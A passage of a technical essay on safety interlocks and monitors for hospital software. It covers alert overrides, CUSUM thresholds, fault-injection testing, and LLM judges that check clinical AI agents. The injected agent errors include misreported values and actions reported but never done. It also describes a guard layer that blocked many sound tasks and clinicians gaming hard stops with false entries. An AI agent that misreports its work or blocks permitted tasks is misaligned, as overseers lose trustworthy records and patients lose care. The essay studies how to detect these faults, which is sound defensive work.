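People also find ways around hard stops. Three of the ten studies that reported on users' experience found that clinicians accepted hard stops poorly. In one, clinicians avoided a template for chemotherapy notes because it contained a hard stop. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering incorrect values to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. In the third, many doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment as quickly as possible, even if this made the record wrong. If an interlock trips falsely too often, such workarounds could make the data its monitor relies on unreliable. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), a medication safety bulletin, recommends involving physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops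 to reduce the risk of workarounds.

False trips can go unnoticed when a stop takes effort to override. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) describes another group's hard stop, which required doctors to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. Doctors phoned after only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the time doctors spent on the phone. Some of the other 97% of the tests may still have been necessary, because some doctors may have wanted the test but decided it was not worth a call.

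Horng and colleagues tested a much milder intervention in their own emergency department in Boston. The software put a red border around the checkbox of any test that someone had already ordered during the visit. In a before-and-after comparison of 184,694 patients in live care, unintended duplicate orders fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for radiology, but did not change significantly for medicines. A hospital can show the border often because a mistaken one takes only a glance from the doctor.

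Few studies of alerts measure patient outcomes. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which found better prescribing. About ten reported on patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. One found more infections after surgery, though its researchers considered the rate acceptable. Most of the 69 studies did not meet the review's quality criteria.

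### Why an override does not prove that an alert was false

Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. The meta-analysis *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) puts the average at 90% for drug-interaction alerts, but the studies varied so much that this average may not describe any one hospital. If every override meant a false alert, nearly all these systems would be far too sensitive.

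Clinicians often have good reason to override a correct alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, found that the most common reasons were that the clinician would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. In such cases the drug interaction may be real, but the clinician has judged the risk acceptable or managed it another way.

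Clinicians also override alerts they should follow. At one 793-bed teaching hospital, they overrode 73% of drug-related alerts over three years, and reviewers considered about 60% of those overrides appropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, clinicians accepted 27, rightly overrode about 44 and wrongly overrode about 29. A hospital that treated every override as a false alert would count 73 false alerts. Even if all 44 justified overrides were of false alerts, which is unlikely, that count would be about 29 too high. Accepted alerts can also be false, and a clinician who follows one may withhold a drug that the patient needs.

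At the same hospital, reviewers agreed with 98% of clinicians' overrides of duplicate-drug alerts, but with only 2% of their overrides of alerts that suggested a different drug or dose because of poor kidney function. Making all alerts less sensitive would have removed many useless duplicate warnings, but also the kidney warnings that clinicians were wrong to override.

A small share of overrides can account for much of the harm. HealthLeaders, a trade outlet, reported that a study in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital followed 2,448 overridden alerts in live care and found that 81.6% of the overrides were appropriate. Inappropriate overrides were six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential drug injuries, according to CRICO, an insurer for Harvard's hospitals. If "six times as likely" refers to the risk per override, the inappropriate overrides, less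 than a fifth of the total, account for more than half of those injuries. Raising the alert threshold to reduce appropriate overrides could easily remove the most important alerts too.

How often clinicians respond also depends on how easy an alert is to ignore. In *Impact of a “Chart Closure” Hard Stop Alert on Prescribing*, Ramirez, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied an alert for primary care doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles. It appeared when a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure was taking neither of two recommended types of drug. At eight clinics, doctors first saw a version that they could ignore, and responded to 6 of 105 alerts (5.7%). The clinics then stopped doctors from closing the patient's chart until they responded, and the response rate rose to 68.2%. The rule behind the alert had not changed, so the low initial rate is weak evidence of how many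 alerts were false. The higher rate is also a poor measure of how many were correct, because clicking on a reason for dismissal counted as a response.

Dismissing the alert silenced it for that patient for 30 to 90 days. In the full study, this kept the alert from appearing at 146 (about one in six) of the 884 visits where one of the drugs seemed to be indicated. Doctors could also avoid the alert by changing the data it relied on, for example by entering a lower blood pressure.

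Expert review helps determine whether overrides were appropriate, but the result depends on the criteria used. Reviewers within each study in the 2020 review agreed well with one another, yet the share of overrides they considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies. For drug-interaction alerts in intensive care, the share was zero in one study from 2016 and 82% in another that began the same year.

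Even alerts that clinicians nearly always override can be hard to remove safely. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, found that switching off drug-interaction alerts for a whole hospital was problematic because doctors' knowledge of the drugs and departments' monitoring of patients varied. For example, a ward that checks potassium every morning doesn't need a warning that may be the only safeguard on a ward without that check. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, add that researchers lack a consistent measure of alert fatigue, so hospitals can't easily use each other's experience as a guide.

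Raw override rates overstate the number of false alerts in most of these systems, so a hospital that relied on them would set its threshold too high. Reviewing a sample of overrides for each type of alert would give a better estimate.

### Losing a tool that staff rely on

When an interlock stops a tool that is working properly, patients lose whatever it was adding to their care. At the Los Angeles clinics that introduced the blood-pressure alert, doctors prescribed one of the recommended drugs at 22% of suitable visits, up from 11%. The gain was about 12 percentage points relative to clinics that did not introduce the alert. If a false trip switched the alert off for 100 suitable visits, around 12 patients would leave without a prescription they would otherwise have received.

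That false trip does fairly little harm, because most of those patients could start the drug at their next visit. At some clinics it might do none, because Ramirez and colleagues found a significant improvement only where pharmacists were also helping to manage patients' medicines. The evidence comes from live care, but the clinics chose whether to use the alert.

Losing a tool can do more harm when clinicians have come to rely on it. The drop in endoscopists' adenoma detection that Ong and colleagues cite may be an example. The underlying study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after AI was introduced. It was not randomised, so part of the drop could reflect a change in the patients or a heavier workload rather than lost skill.

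If the drop is real, hospitals that judge a tool by the improvement it brought will underestimate the harm of switching it off. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 30% of patients before they have AI, 34% with it, and 24% after losing it. The tool seems to add four percentage points, but a false trip lowers detection by ten. At a clinic that does 20 colonoscopies a day, two patients a day would leave with an adenoma that the AI would have helped to find, and their next examination might be years away.

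This is a reason for a higher threshold only if the faulty tool is still of some use. If the tool has silently stopped marking adenomas, a day of using it harms patients as much as a day with it switched off, and possibly more, because the endoscopists think it is still working. In that case, lost skill makes both false trips and late trips more harmful and gives no reason to move the threshold. Regular practice without AI would reduce the harm from both.

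The harm caused by an outage of a hospital's entire record system is a poor guide to the harm caused by a false trip. The outage also removes laboratory results, notes and orders, which remain available when an interlock stops one score.

### Faults that nobody stopped

The malfunctions that Wright and colleagues reconstructed in Boston give some idea of what patients lose when detection is late in live care. More thyroid reminders went missing each month as more patients with the new drug code became due for a test. In a fault like this, far more reminders go missing in the last months of delay than in the first. If the monthly number grew steadily over the roughly 27 months of visible failure, a monitor that tripped nine months after the first missing reminder would have limited the loss to about 1,100 reminders instead of 9,774.

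Nobody knows how many patients this harmed. If a thyroid reminder changes what doctors do about as often as the blood-pressure alert did in Los Angeles, the 9,774 missing reminders would mean that doctors did not order about 1,150 tests. This estimate is very rough because the two tools differ and one patient can account for several reminders.

The opposite fault sent clinicians nearly 3,700 unwarranted recommendations a day for aspirin and similar drugs. A busy doctor might follow one of them, or stop reading alerts and miss a correct one.

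The sepsis model that the University of Michigan switched off in April 2020 also produced too many alerts. The pandemic that caused them had reached Michigan in March, so the fault probably lasted for weeks before the shutdown. Nobody has measured how the delay or the shutdown affected patients.

People complain when they receive too many alerts but not when alerts are missing, which helps to explain why the thyroid fault lasted for years. An interlock is therefore much more useful when a fault stops the software from sending alerts than when it causes a sudden surge. Staff may notice a surge almost as soon as the interlock detects it, and then the harm from false trips can outweigh the benefit of the little time saved.

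A hospital could use this difference by setting different thresholds for the two halves of a two-sided CUSUM. In the worked example, it could set h = 3 for a fall in the share of patients flagged and h = 5 for a rise. It would then detect a fall of one standard deviation in 6.4 days on average instead of 8.4, but a rise of the same size would take 10.4 days. False trips would increase from 2.2 a year to 3.5, and nearly all of them would come from the chart for falls.

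### Counting both harms in patients

Studies like these can't supply the ratio needed to calculate harm to patients, but a hospital can estimate it by counting patients. Suppose the invented hospital's sepsis score normally gets two patients a day treated earlier than the paper checklist would. When the new analyser reads lactate slightly too low, the score misses some of them, and two patients every five days lose their early treatment, an average of 0.4 patients for each day of the fault.

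If a false trip keeps the score off for 12 hours, one patient loses early treatment. The false trip is therefore as bad as 2.5 faulty days. Suppose the hospital uses a one-sided CUSUM, which watches only for a fall in the share of patients flagged. With one fault every two years, the yearly cost is then equivalent to 6.9 faulty days at h = 4, 6.2 at h = 5 and 6.5 at h = 6, so h = 5 is the best whole-number threshold. For the same one-sided chart, other assumptions give other thresholds:

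| Situation | Cost of a false trip, in faulty days | Best threshold h |
|---|---|---|
| Score back after 12 hours | 2.5 | 5 |
| Score back after 4 hours | 0.8 | 4 |
| Score back after 2 hours | 0.4 | 3 |
| Back after 12 hours, but staff out of practice, so its loss costs twice as much | 5 | 6 |
| Back after 12 hours, but low scores falsely reassure nurses, so one patient loses out each faulty day | 1 | 4 |

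The time the score stays off after a false trip makes the largest difference here and is the easiest to measure. A hospital that can check and restart its score within two hours can use a much more sensitive interlock than one that needs until the next afternoon. The hospital can time the check and restart in a drill before the interlock goes live. How much staff rely on the score is harder to measure, but the hospital could compare how quickly they recognise sepsis with and without it.

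In the example, even a trip on a real fault delays treatment for some patients. The faulty score gets 1.6 patients a day treated early, so switching it off for a 12-hour repair means 0.8 fewer patients are treated early. The stop makes up for this loss only if the fault would otherwise have lasted at least two more days. The thyroid reminder failed for years, so a stop would easily have met that condition. If engineers are already repairing a fault, it may be better to leave the score on and tell the nurses not to trust a low result.

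## Testing with injected faults, and whether the thresholds hold in practice

Real faults are too rare for a hospital to measure how fast its interlock trips. In a perturbation test, engineers inject known faults into a copy of the system's data and record whether and when the interlock trips. They know exactly when each fault begins and can repeat it hundreds of times without endangering a patient. But people disagree about whether a threshold chosen this way will still work in a hospital, where faults come without warning and the patients differ from those in the test data.

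### Building the test

The engineers start with a list of faults, each in several sizes. For the invented hospital, which might run an imaging model as well as the sepsis score, the list could look like this:

| Fault | How to inject it | Sizes to test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feed | Delete lactate results | One ward, half the wards, all wards |
| Changed units | Divide lactate by nine | 10%, 50% or 100% of results |
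| Stale values | Repeat each patient's last result instead of the new one | For 2, 6 or 24 hours |
| Remapped codes | File another test's results under the code for lactate | 10%, 50% or 100% of results |
| New scanner or analyser | Filter the images or shift the readings | 0.5, 1 or 2 standard deviations |
| New model version | Swap in a version that misses more sepsis | 2, 5 or 10 percentage points more |
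| Changed population | Resample recorded patients so that more are over 80 | 10, 20 or 40 percentage points more |

Engineers learn most about the threshold from small injected faults, because almost any threshold will catch a feed that has gone completely dead. They should also run the score on past patients with known diagnoses, to see whether each injected change makes its predictions worse. If a shift to an older population doesn't make them worse, an interlock meant to guard against worse predictions should ignore that shift.

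The test also needs changes that are meant to be harmless, such as a renamed field with the correct mapping or a new analyser that gives equivalent readings. Without them, a monitor that trips on any change would get a perfect result.

Some faults look the same but call for different responses. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) injected faults between AI agents and a simulated patient record. In one of them, the agent sends an order and the record system times out. The agent gets the same message whether or not the system has saved the order. Retrying is right if the order was lost, but duplicates it if the system saved it. With one model, automatic retries created duplicates in 51 of 60 such cases. Testing only lost orders would have made retrying look safe.

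Each fault should begin at a random time, suddenly in some runs and gradually in others. The lactate fault had no visible effect for two hours because it began at night, so a test that always started its faults at noon would underestimate the delay. *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems*, which tests England's monitoring for disease outbreaks, varied the start date of its simulated outbreaks across the year in two-day steps.

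Every run with an injected fault also needs an otherwise identical run without it. In *Can long-term historical data from electronic medical records improve surveillance for epidemics*, Zheng, Woodall and colleagues (2018) took recorded daily counts of respiratory infections from a veterans' health system in Maryland and added the cases that a simulated influenza epidemic would have caused. They ran each monitor for 80 days on the counts with and without the epidemic, and repeated this with the epidemic starting in each week of the year. If an alarm occurred on the same day in both versions, they did not count it as a detection. Without this comparison, a false alarm just after the onset would have looked like a very fast detection.

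Other ways of counting delay can make a monitor look faster than it is. *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled* records a delay of zero if the first alarm comes before the outbreak, so a monitor that raised false alarms every week would seem to have no delay. The English framework requires alarms on three consecutive days but dates the detection to the first of them. An interlock that followed this rule could not trip until the third day, so its real delay would be two days longer than the one recorded in the evaluation.

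Some injected faults never take effect, for instance because nobody on the ward has blood taken that night. Zhan and colleagues keep these runs in the total. Excluding them would make each safeguard's result depend on which runs happened to reach the fault.

The measured delay is the difference between two timestamps, often from different computers, so clock errors can distort it. If the clock on the computer that injects the fault is three minutes fast, a trip two minutes after the fault seems to come one minute before it. An error of this size hardly matters for an hourly check, but it would ruin the test of an interlock that has to block an output within seconds. Engineers should synchronise the clocks before the test, and log when each faulty value reached the score as well as when it left the laboratory.

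The engineers can save the monitor's signal from every run and apply many thresholds to it afterwards, as Zheng and colleagues did. This threshold sweep takes almost no extra work once the runs are complete. However, the threshold that does best in the sweep will have done so partly by luck, so the engineers should test it again on patients and faults they have not used before. In the power-line simulations, 17 of 60 detectors exceeded their limit on false signals when the researchers tried them on new episodes. Zhan and colleagues split their tasks by patient, with 12 groups of patients for development and 88 for the final test, so that no patient appeared in both.

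### The activity monitoring curve

A sweep gives a mean delay and a rate of false trips for each threshold. Plotting one against the other produces the activity monitoring curve, which takes its name from *Activity Monitoring* (1999), by Fawcett and Provost. In a later talk with the same title, Provost (2001) used examples such as telephone fraud and network intrusion, and advised counting false alarms per unit of time. For a fault of one standard deviation and the one-sided CUSUM from the worked example, the theoretical curve passes through these points:

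| Threshold h | False trips a month | Mean delay in days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 10.4 |

When detection delay is plotted against false trips, the curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. Zheng and colleagues found the same shape with simulated epidemics, where a small change in the false-alarm rate altered the delay much more when the rate was low than when it was high. An ideal monitor would be in the bottom left corner, with no false trips and no delay.

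A hospital can use this plot to find the delay for a fixed rate of false trips, or the rate of false trips for a delay set by the time to harm. At one false trip a year, or 0.08 a month, the delay is about 8.4 days. If the hospital needs a mean delay of five days, it has to accept just over half a false trip a month. It should plot the share of faults that miss the deadline instead of the mean delay, since a mean of five days still leaves many faults undetected on the fifth day.

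A hospital can set the threshold to minimize the total harm from false trips and detection delay. Suppose again that a false trip is as bad as one day of the fault, and that a fault occurs every two years. One extra false trip a month then does as much harm each year as 12 days of the fault, while detecting each fault a day sooner prevents an average of half a day of the fault a year. The extra false trips are therefore worthwhile only if they shorten the delay by at least 24 days. Lowering h from 5 to 4 shortens the delay by about 34 days for each extra monthly false trip, but lowering it from 4 to 3 shortens it by only about 12, so the hospital should choose h = 4. A hospital that wants warnings as well as a stop can use two thresholds, such as h = 2 for the warning and h = 4 for the stop.

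The plot is also a fair way to compare monitors, because it shows their delays at every rate of false trips. Zheng and colleagues compared a simple method that used the last seven days of counts with a seasonal model that used two to four years. The seasonal model detected the simulated epidemics sooner at every false-alarm rate below 10% a day. At 1% a day, it detected them about 14 to 16 days sooner when the counts came from diagnosis codes alone, and about 5 days sooner when the counts also used the text of doctors' notes.

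A mean delay leaves out missed faults, and so does a curve based on it. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* avoids this by counting every undetected outbreak as a 28-day delay. *A Generalization of the AMOC Curve* sets a maximum meaningful delay and plots how much of that time remains when the monitor detects the outbreak. For an interlock, that would be the time left before the deadline.

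All four approaches set their thresholds at points on the same curve. If the curve from the test is wrong for the hospital, all four thresholds will be poor.

### How many faults to inject

An interlock that catches every fault in a small test may still miss many in practice. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all of n independent faults is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest plausible miss rate, which is close to 3/n for large n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have had more than 30 patients and not yet seen a particular complication.

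Eide and Holt apply the rule to their proposed tests for care robots. They calculate that a robot that detects all 15 simulated falls could still miss about 19% of falls. The exact figure is 18%, because the rule slightly overestimates the possible miss rate with so few trials. Proving that a robot meets their limit of one needless interruption per 100 transfers would take about 300 transfers with no needless interruptions, but they require data from only 20.

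| To show that the miss rate is below | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers apply to each fault separately, because an interlock that never misses a dead feed may miss every case of stale values. The list for the invented hospital has seven faults in three sizes, each with a sudden and a gradual onset, which makes 42 combinations. To show a miss rate below 5% for each one, the engineers would need about 2,500 runs in total with no misses. Software can replay that many overnight, but the runs also have to be independent. If the engineers inject the same fault 59 times into the same week of data, they learn mostly about that week. Zhan and colleagues carried out 127,861 evaluations, but warn that these are not independent patients.

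### How long to run without a fault

The same rule applies to running time. If an interlock runs for T years without a fault or a trip, its true rate of false trips is probably below 3/T a year. To support a claim of at most one false trip a year, a hospital needs three fault-free years with no false trips, 4.7 years with one, or 6.3 years with two.

An interlock that only just meets the limit of one false trip a year would almost certainly fail this test, because it has a 5% chance of going three years without a false trip. An interlock with a true rate of one false trip in ten years has a 74% chance of passing. A hospital therefore needs an interlock with a true rate well below the limit to prove that it meets the limit.

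Published tests seldom run this long. Zheng and colleagues compared their monitors at a false-alarm rate of 1% a day, measured over one year. That rate produces about four false alarms in a year, so by chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter of the measured rate to two and a half times as high.

A hospital can get more fault-free time by replaying old records or by combining similar wards. Ten wards would collect three years of fault-free time in less than four months, provided their false trips are independent. The engineers must be sure that the old records contain no fault, or they will count a correct trip as a false one.

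### Injected errors in the work of AI agents

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested language models as judges of other AI agents that looked up results and placed orders in a simulated hospital record. The judges only gave verdicts, but a judge that could block a dangerous order before anyone carried it out would act as an interlock on single outputs.

Ghafouri began with 193 correct records of completed tasks and made 416 copies, each with one clinical error. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as a different order of fields or an extra zero after a decimal. Six judges evaluated all of them separately, with different amounts of information.

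When the judges had only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not distinguish them from the faulty ones. With the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data it received, they detected 84% of the errors on average and flagged 6% of the correct records. Most of the benefit came from the actions and the data. The agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made the judges worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value. The harmless edits made little difference to the results, so the judges were not simply reacting to edits in the record.

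Ghafouri also tried the original benchmark's grader, which knows the correct answers, and a checker with fixed rules. The table shows the share of errors each one caught:

| Injected error | Number | Grader | Fixed rules | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
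| Order contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never done | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The fixed rules and the judges missed different errors, and together they caught 97% of the errors. This average doesn't show how detection varied by type of error, so a hospital should set a separate target for each fault on its list. The judges' majority vote caught all 18 dose errors, but with so few cases its true miss rate could still be about 15%. One judge, MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses.

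Misreported values were the hardest faults to catch. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts that had passed a faulty record. In nine of them, the judge had noted that the value contradicted the patient's record but still called the agent's work safe. The judge already had the evidence it needed in those nine cases, but a firmer rule for handling contradictions might have changed its verdict.

These results need correcting before anyone uses them to predict false blocks in a hospital. Excluding the harmless edits, about two-thirds of the test records were faulty, so nearly every warning from a good judge was right. Ghafouri calculates that 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct if only 1% of actions were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. At the 1% rate, an interlock based on that judge would therefore block three sound actions for every faulty one. The fixed rules could not raise a false alarm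 in this test, because Ghafouri had used them to choose the correct records.

Only fault-free runs can show how much good work a safeguard prevents. Zhan and colleagues tested MedGuard, a layer of software that checks what an agent reads from the patient record and writes to it. On tasks that the agents could do without faults, injected faults made them fail in 32% to 68% of runs, and MedGuard raised the success rate by 14 to 47 percentage points. But in one set of tasks, with a model called Qwen3.5, the results were very different:

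| Qwen3.5 | Without MedGuard | With MedGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe changes to the record, in 435 runs with faults | 12 | 0 |
| Tasks completed, in 138 runs without faults | 125 | 69 |

MedGuard prevented every unsafe change, but it also stopped the agent from completing many ordinary tasks. The researchers traced this to a general error message that MedGuard had substituted for more detailed ones. The general message didn't explain how to correct a request, so the agent kept repeating the same one. An evaluator who injected faults and counted only unsafe changes would have recommended MedGuard for these tasks.

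The results also depended on when the fault occurred. In the standard test, a temporary failure sometimes occurred during MedGuard's preliminary check, before the agent had made a request. When the researchers moved the failure to the agent's request, one model performed slightly worse with MedGuard than without it, although MedGuard had helped that model in the main test.

### Faults in systems with many parts

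A clinical assistant may combine a search tool, a language model and several databases. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incident reports from systems of this kind, mostly outside medicine, and sorted them into 23 types of fault. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while passing all its health checks. People took 4.2 days on average to discover these silent faults, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

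In one incident, a routine job changed how a system indexed its documents but not how it encoded users' questions. The average similarity between the questions and the documents it retrieved fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The language model went on writing fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

Paul and Nandy then injected all 23 faults into a six-component test system, 100 times each, with and without various safeguards. One safeguard was a circuit breaker, which cuts off a component after five failures in 30 seconds and supplies a prepared response instead. It reduced the average number of components a fault reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Another safeguard, a quality gate, blocked the retrieved documents if their average similarity to the question was below 0.62, and a second gate checked the final answer against the documents. Together, the two gates caught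 73% of silent faults before they reached users.

The gate's threshold of 0.62 would have caught the fall to 0.41, but not a fall to 0.65. These results don't show whether 0.62 is a good choice, because Paul and Nandy give no rate of false trips. A gate that blocked half of all sound answers could have caught just as many faults. Without a false-trip rate, the results also cannot be plotted on an activity monitoring curve.

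### One threshold, three cohorts

*KAISEN*, a preprint that uses only synthetic patients, tests a full range of thresholds. The researchers simulated 16 diseases in three separately generated cohorts, which gave 48 runs at each threshold. A CUSUM monitored the gap in a risk model's error rates between commercially insured patients and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. Each reading covered 1,200 patients. After 20 readings, the researchers made the model miss ill patients in the uninsured and Medicaid group increasingly often.

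They set the threshold at four, six or eight times the standard deviation of the first eight readings:

| Threshold | Faults detected | Mean delay, detected faults | Mean delay, each miss counted as 20 readings | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 59 | 11 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 27 | 5 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 11 | 3 |

Doubling the threshold cut false alarms by four-fifths and led to only three more missed faults. From the totals, the strictest setting looks like a good choice for anyone who can accept the extra delay, during which a faulty model would score another 1,000 to 2,000 patients.

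The totals are misleading because the errors depended much more on the cohort than on the disease. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and seven of the eight missed faults came from another. The monitor missed the same seven faults at all three thresholds, so none of these thresholds would help a hospital resembling that cohort. A hospital resembling the cohort with the false alarms would want a higher threshold.

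The researchers' method of setting the threshold contributed to this. The cohort with the missed faults had the noisiest readings at the start, so it received the highest threshold, even though noise already made its faults hard to detect. All three cohorts came from the same simulation and differed only by chance. Real hospitals also differ in their patients, laboratories and ways of working, so the problem is probably worse between them. However, three cohorts are too few to estimate how often a threshold would fail to transfer.

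### Does a tested threshold transfer?

The argument for trusting the test is strongest for technical faults, because dividing lactate by nine affects the score in the same way as a real change of units. If engineers inject the fault into the hospital's own recorded data, the test also covers the hospital's quiet nights, winter infections and missing results. They can base the faults on real incidents, such as those that Paul and Nandy collected or the drug code change that caused thyroid reminders to go missing in Boston.

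Comparisons between monitors may also carry over to practice better than their exact delays do. Zheng and colleagues tried their two methods on both synthetic and recorded counts, and the seasonal model was faster on both. A hospital could therefore use a perturbation test to choose between monitors even if it doesn't trust the delays.

Zheng and colleagues then ran both methods on recorded data from the summer of 2009, when an influenza pandemic reached Baltimore. The seasonal model gave more correct alarms overall, but both methods gave their first correct alarm on the same day, so the lead of 5 to 16 days seen in the simulations disappeared. The real outbreak began with a large peak that either method could detect, whereas the simulated epidemic grew more gradually. One outbreak can't refute the simulations, but it shows that a delay measured on one shape of fault may not hold for another.

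Sceptics can also point to faults that nobody thought to inject. Paul and Nandy cite a survey of 160 papers on failure analysis and fault injection that found discrepancies between simulated and real failures. Zhan and colleagues broke one of MedGuard's assumptions by testing a case where the record system saved a change but did not show it immediately. All four models they tried with MedGuard failed in all 60 runs.

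*KAISEN* gives a similar warning about tests that look perfect. It describes a diagnostic for determining whether a gap between patient groups came from the model or from errors in the recorded diagnoses. The diagnostic was right in all 144 standard cases, where it was given the correct data columns. Given the wrong columns, it failed to identify the model as the cause in any of 48 cases, and in 36 of them it reported no significant problem. Nothing in its output indicated that it was examining the wrong data.

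A perturbation test gives good evidence that an interlock can catch the injected faults, and it is a reasonable basis for comparing monitors. It does not reliably predict how many faults the interlock will miss in a year, because that depends on which faults occur. The false-trip rate is the result least likely to transfer from another hospital, but it is also the one a hospital can most easily measure for itself.

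### Trying the interlock in shadow mode

A hospital can run the interlock in shadow mode, where its trips have no effect on care. Staff log each trip and later determine whether there was a fault. This tests the interlock on the hospital's own patients and data feeds, including delays and gaps that a recorded dataset may not preserve.

Three months in shadow mode is a short test. If the interlock doesn't trip in that time, its true rate could still be as high as 12 false trips a year. The hospital may also see no real faults in those months. Engineers can make up for this by copying the live feed and injecting faults into the copy, while a second instance of the monitor runs on the unaltered feed for comparison. They would then know exactly when each fault began and still be testing on current patient data.

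Shadow mode cannot show how clinicians will respond to a stop, or what workarounds they will use when one gets in their way, because nobody loses the score when the interlock trips. At Penda Health's clinics, for example, showing clinicians the red alerts made little difference until coaching began, and shadow mode alone could not have shown this. The hospital also needs drills to find out how long the wards take to clear old scores and switch to the paper checklist.

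If the sepsis score is also in shadow mode, monitoring of patient outcomes has to restart when the score goes live, because clinicians will then prevent some of the cases it predicts.

### Local baselines and retests

*KAISEN* recommends choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, setting the threshold on fault-free data from the site where the monitor will run, and repeating this whenever the population changes. Local adaptation can improve the signal as well as the threshold. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* injected a simulated influenza epidemic into recorded data and compared a national list of diagnosis codes with one adapted to the local health system. The adapted list led to earlier detection at any given false-alarm rate.

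A small hospital may not have enough data for this. Zheng and colleagues could not fit their seasonal model to the strictest definition of a respiratory infection, which also required a fever, because fewer than one case a day met it. A small hospital could pool data with similar hospitals, or use simple checks on units and missing feeds that need no baseline.

An update can make a good baseline wrong. Suppose a new version of the sepsis score is as accurate as the old one but flags 7.5% of patients instead of 8%. That is a shift of a third of a standard deviation, and with h = 4 it cuts the mean time between false trips from 338 days to about 52. The hospital needs a new baseline, but if the update also introduced a fault, the new baseline would include the faulty readings as normal. Engineers should therefore check the new version on past patients with known diagnoses before collecting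 the new baseline.

Hospitals should repeat the perturbation test after any update to the model, the monitor or the data feeds. The earlier result applies only to the old system, so the count of faults caught without a miss restarts at zero. The fault list and the software for injecting faults are already in place, so most of the work is checking the results. Hospitals can add each real fault they discover to the list, exactly as it occurred, so that later versions of the interlock are tested against it.
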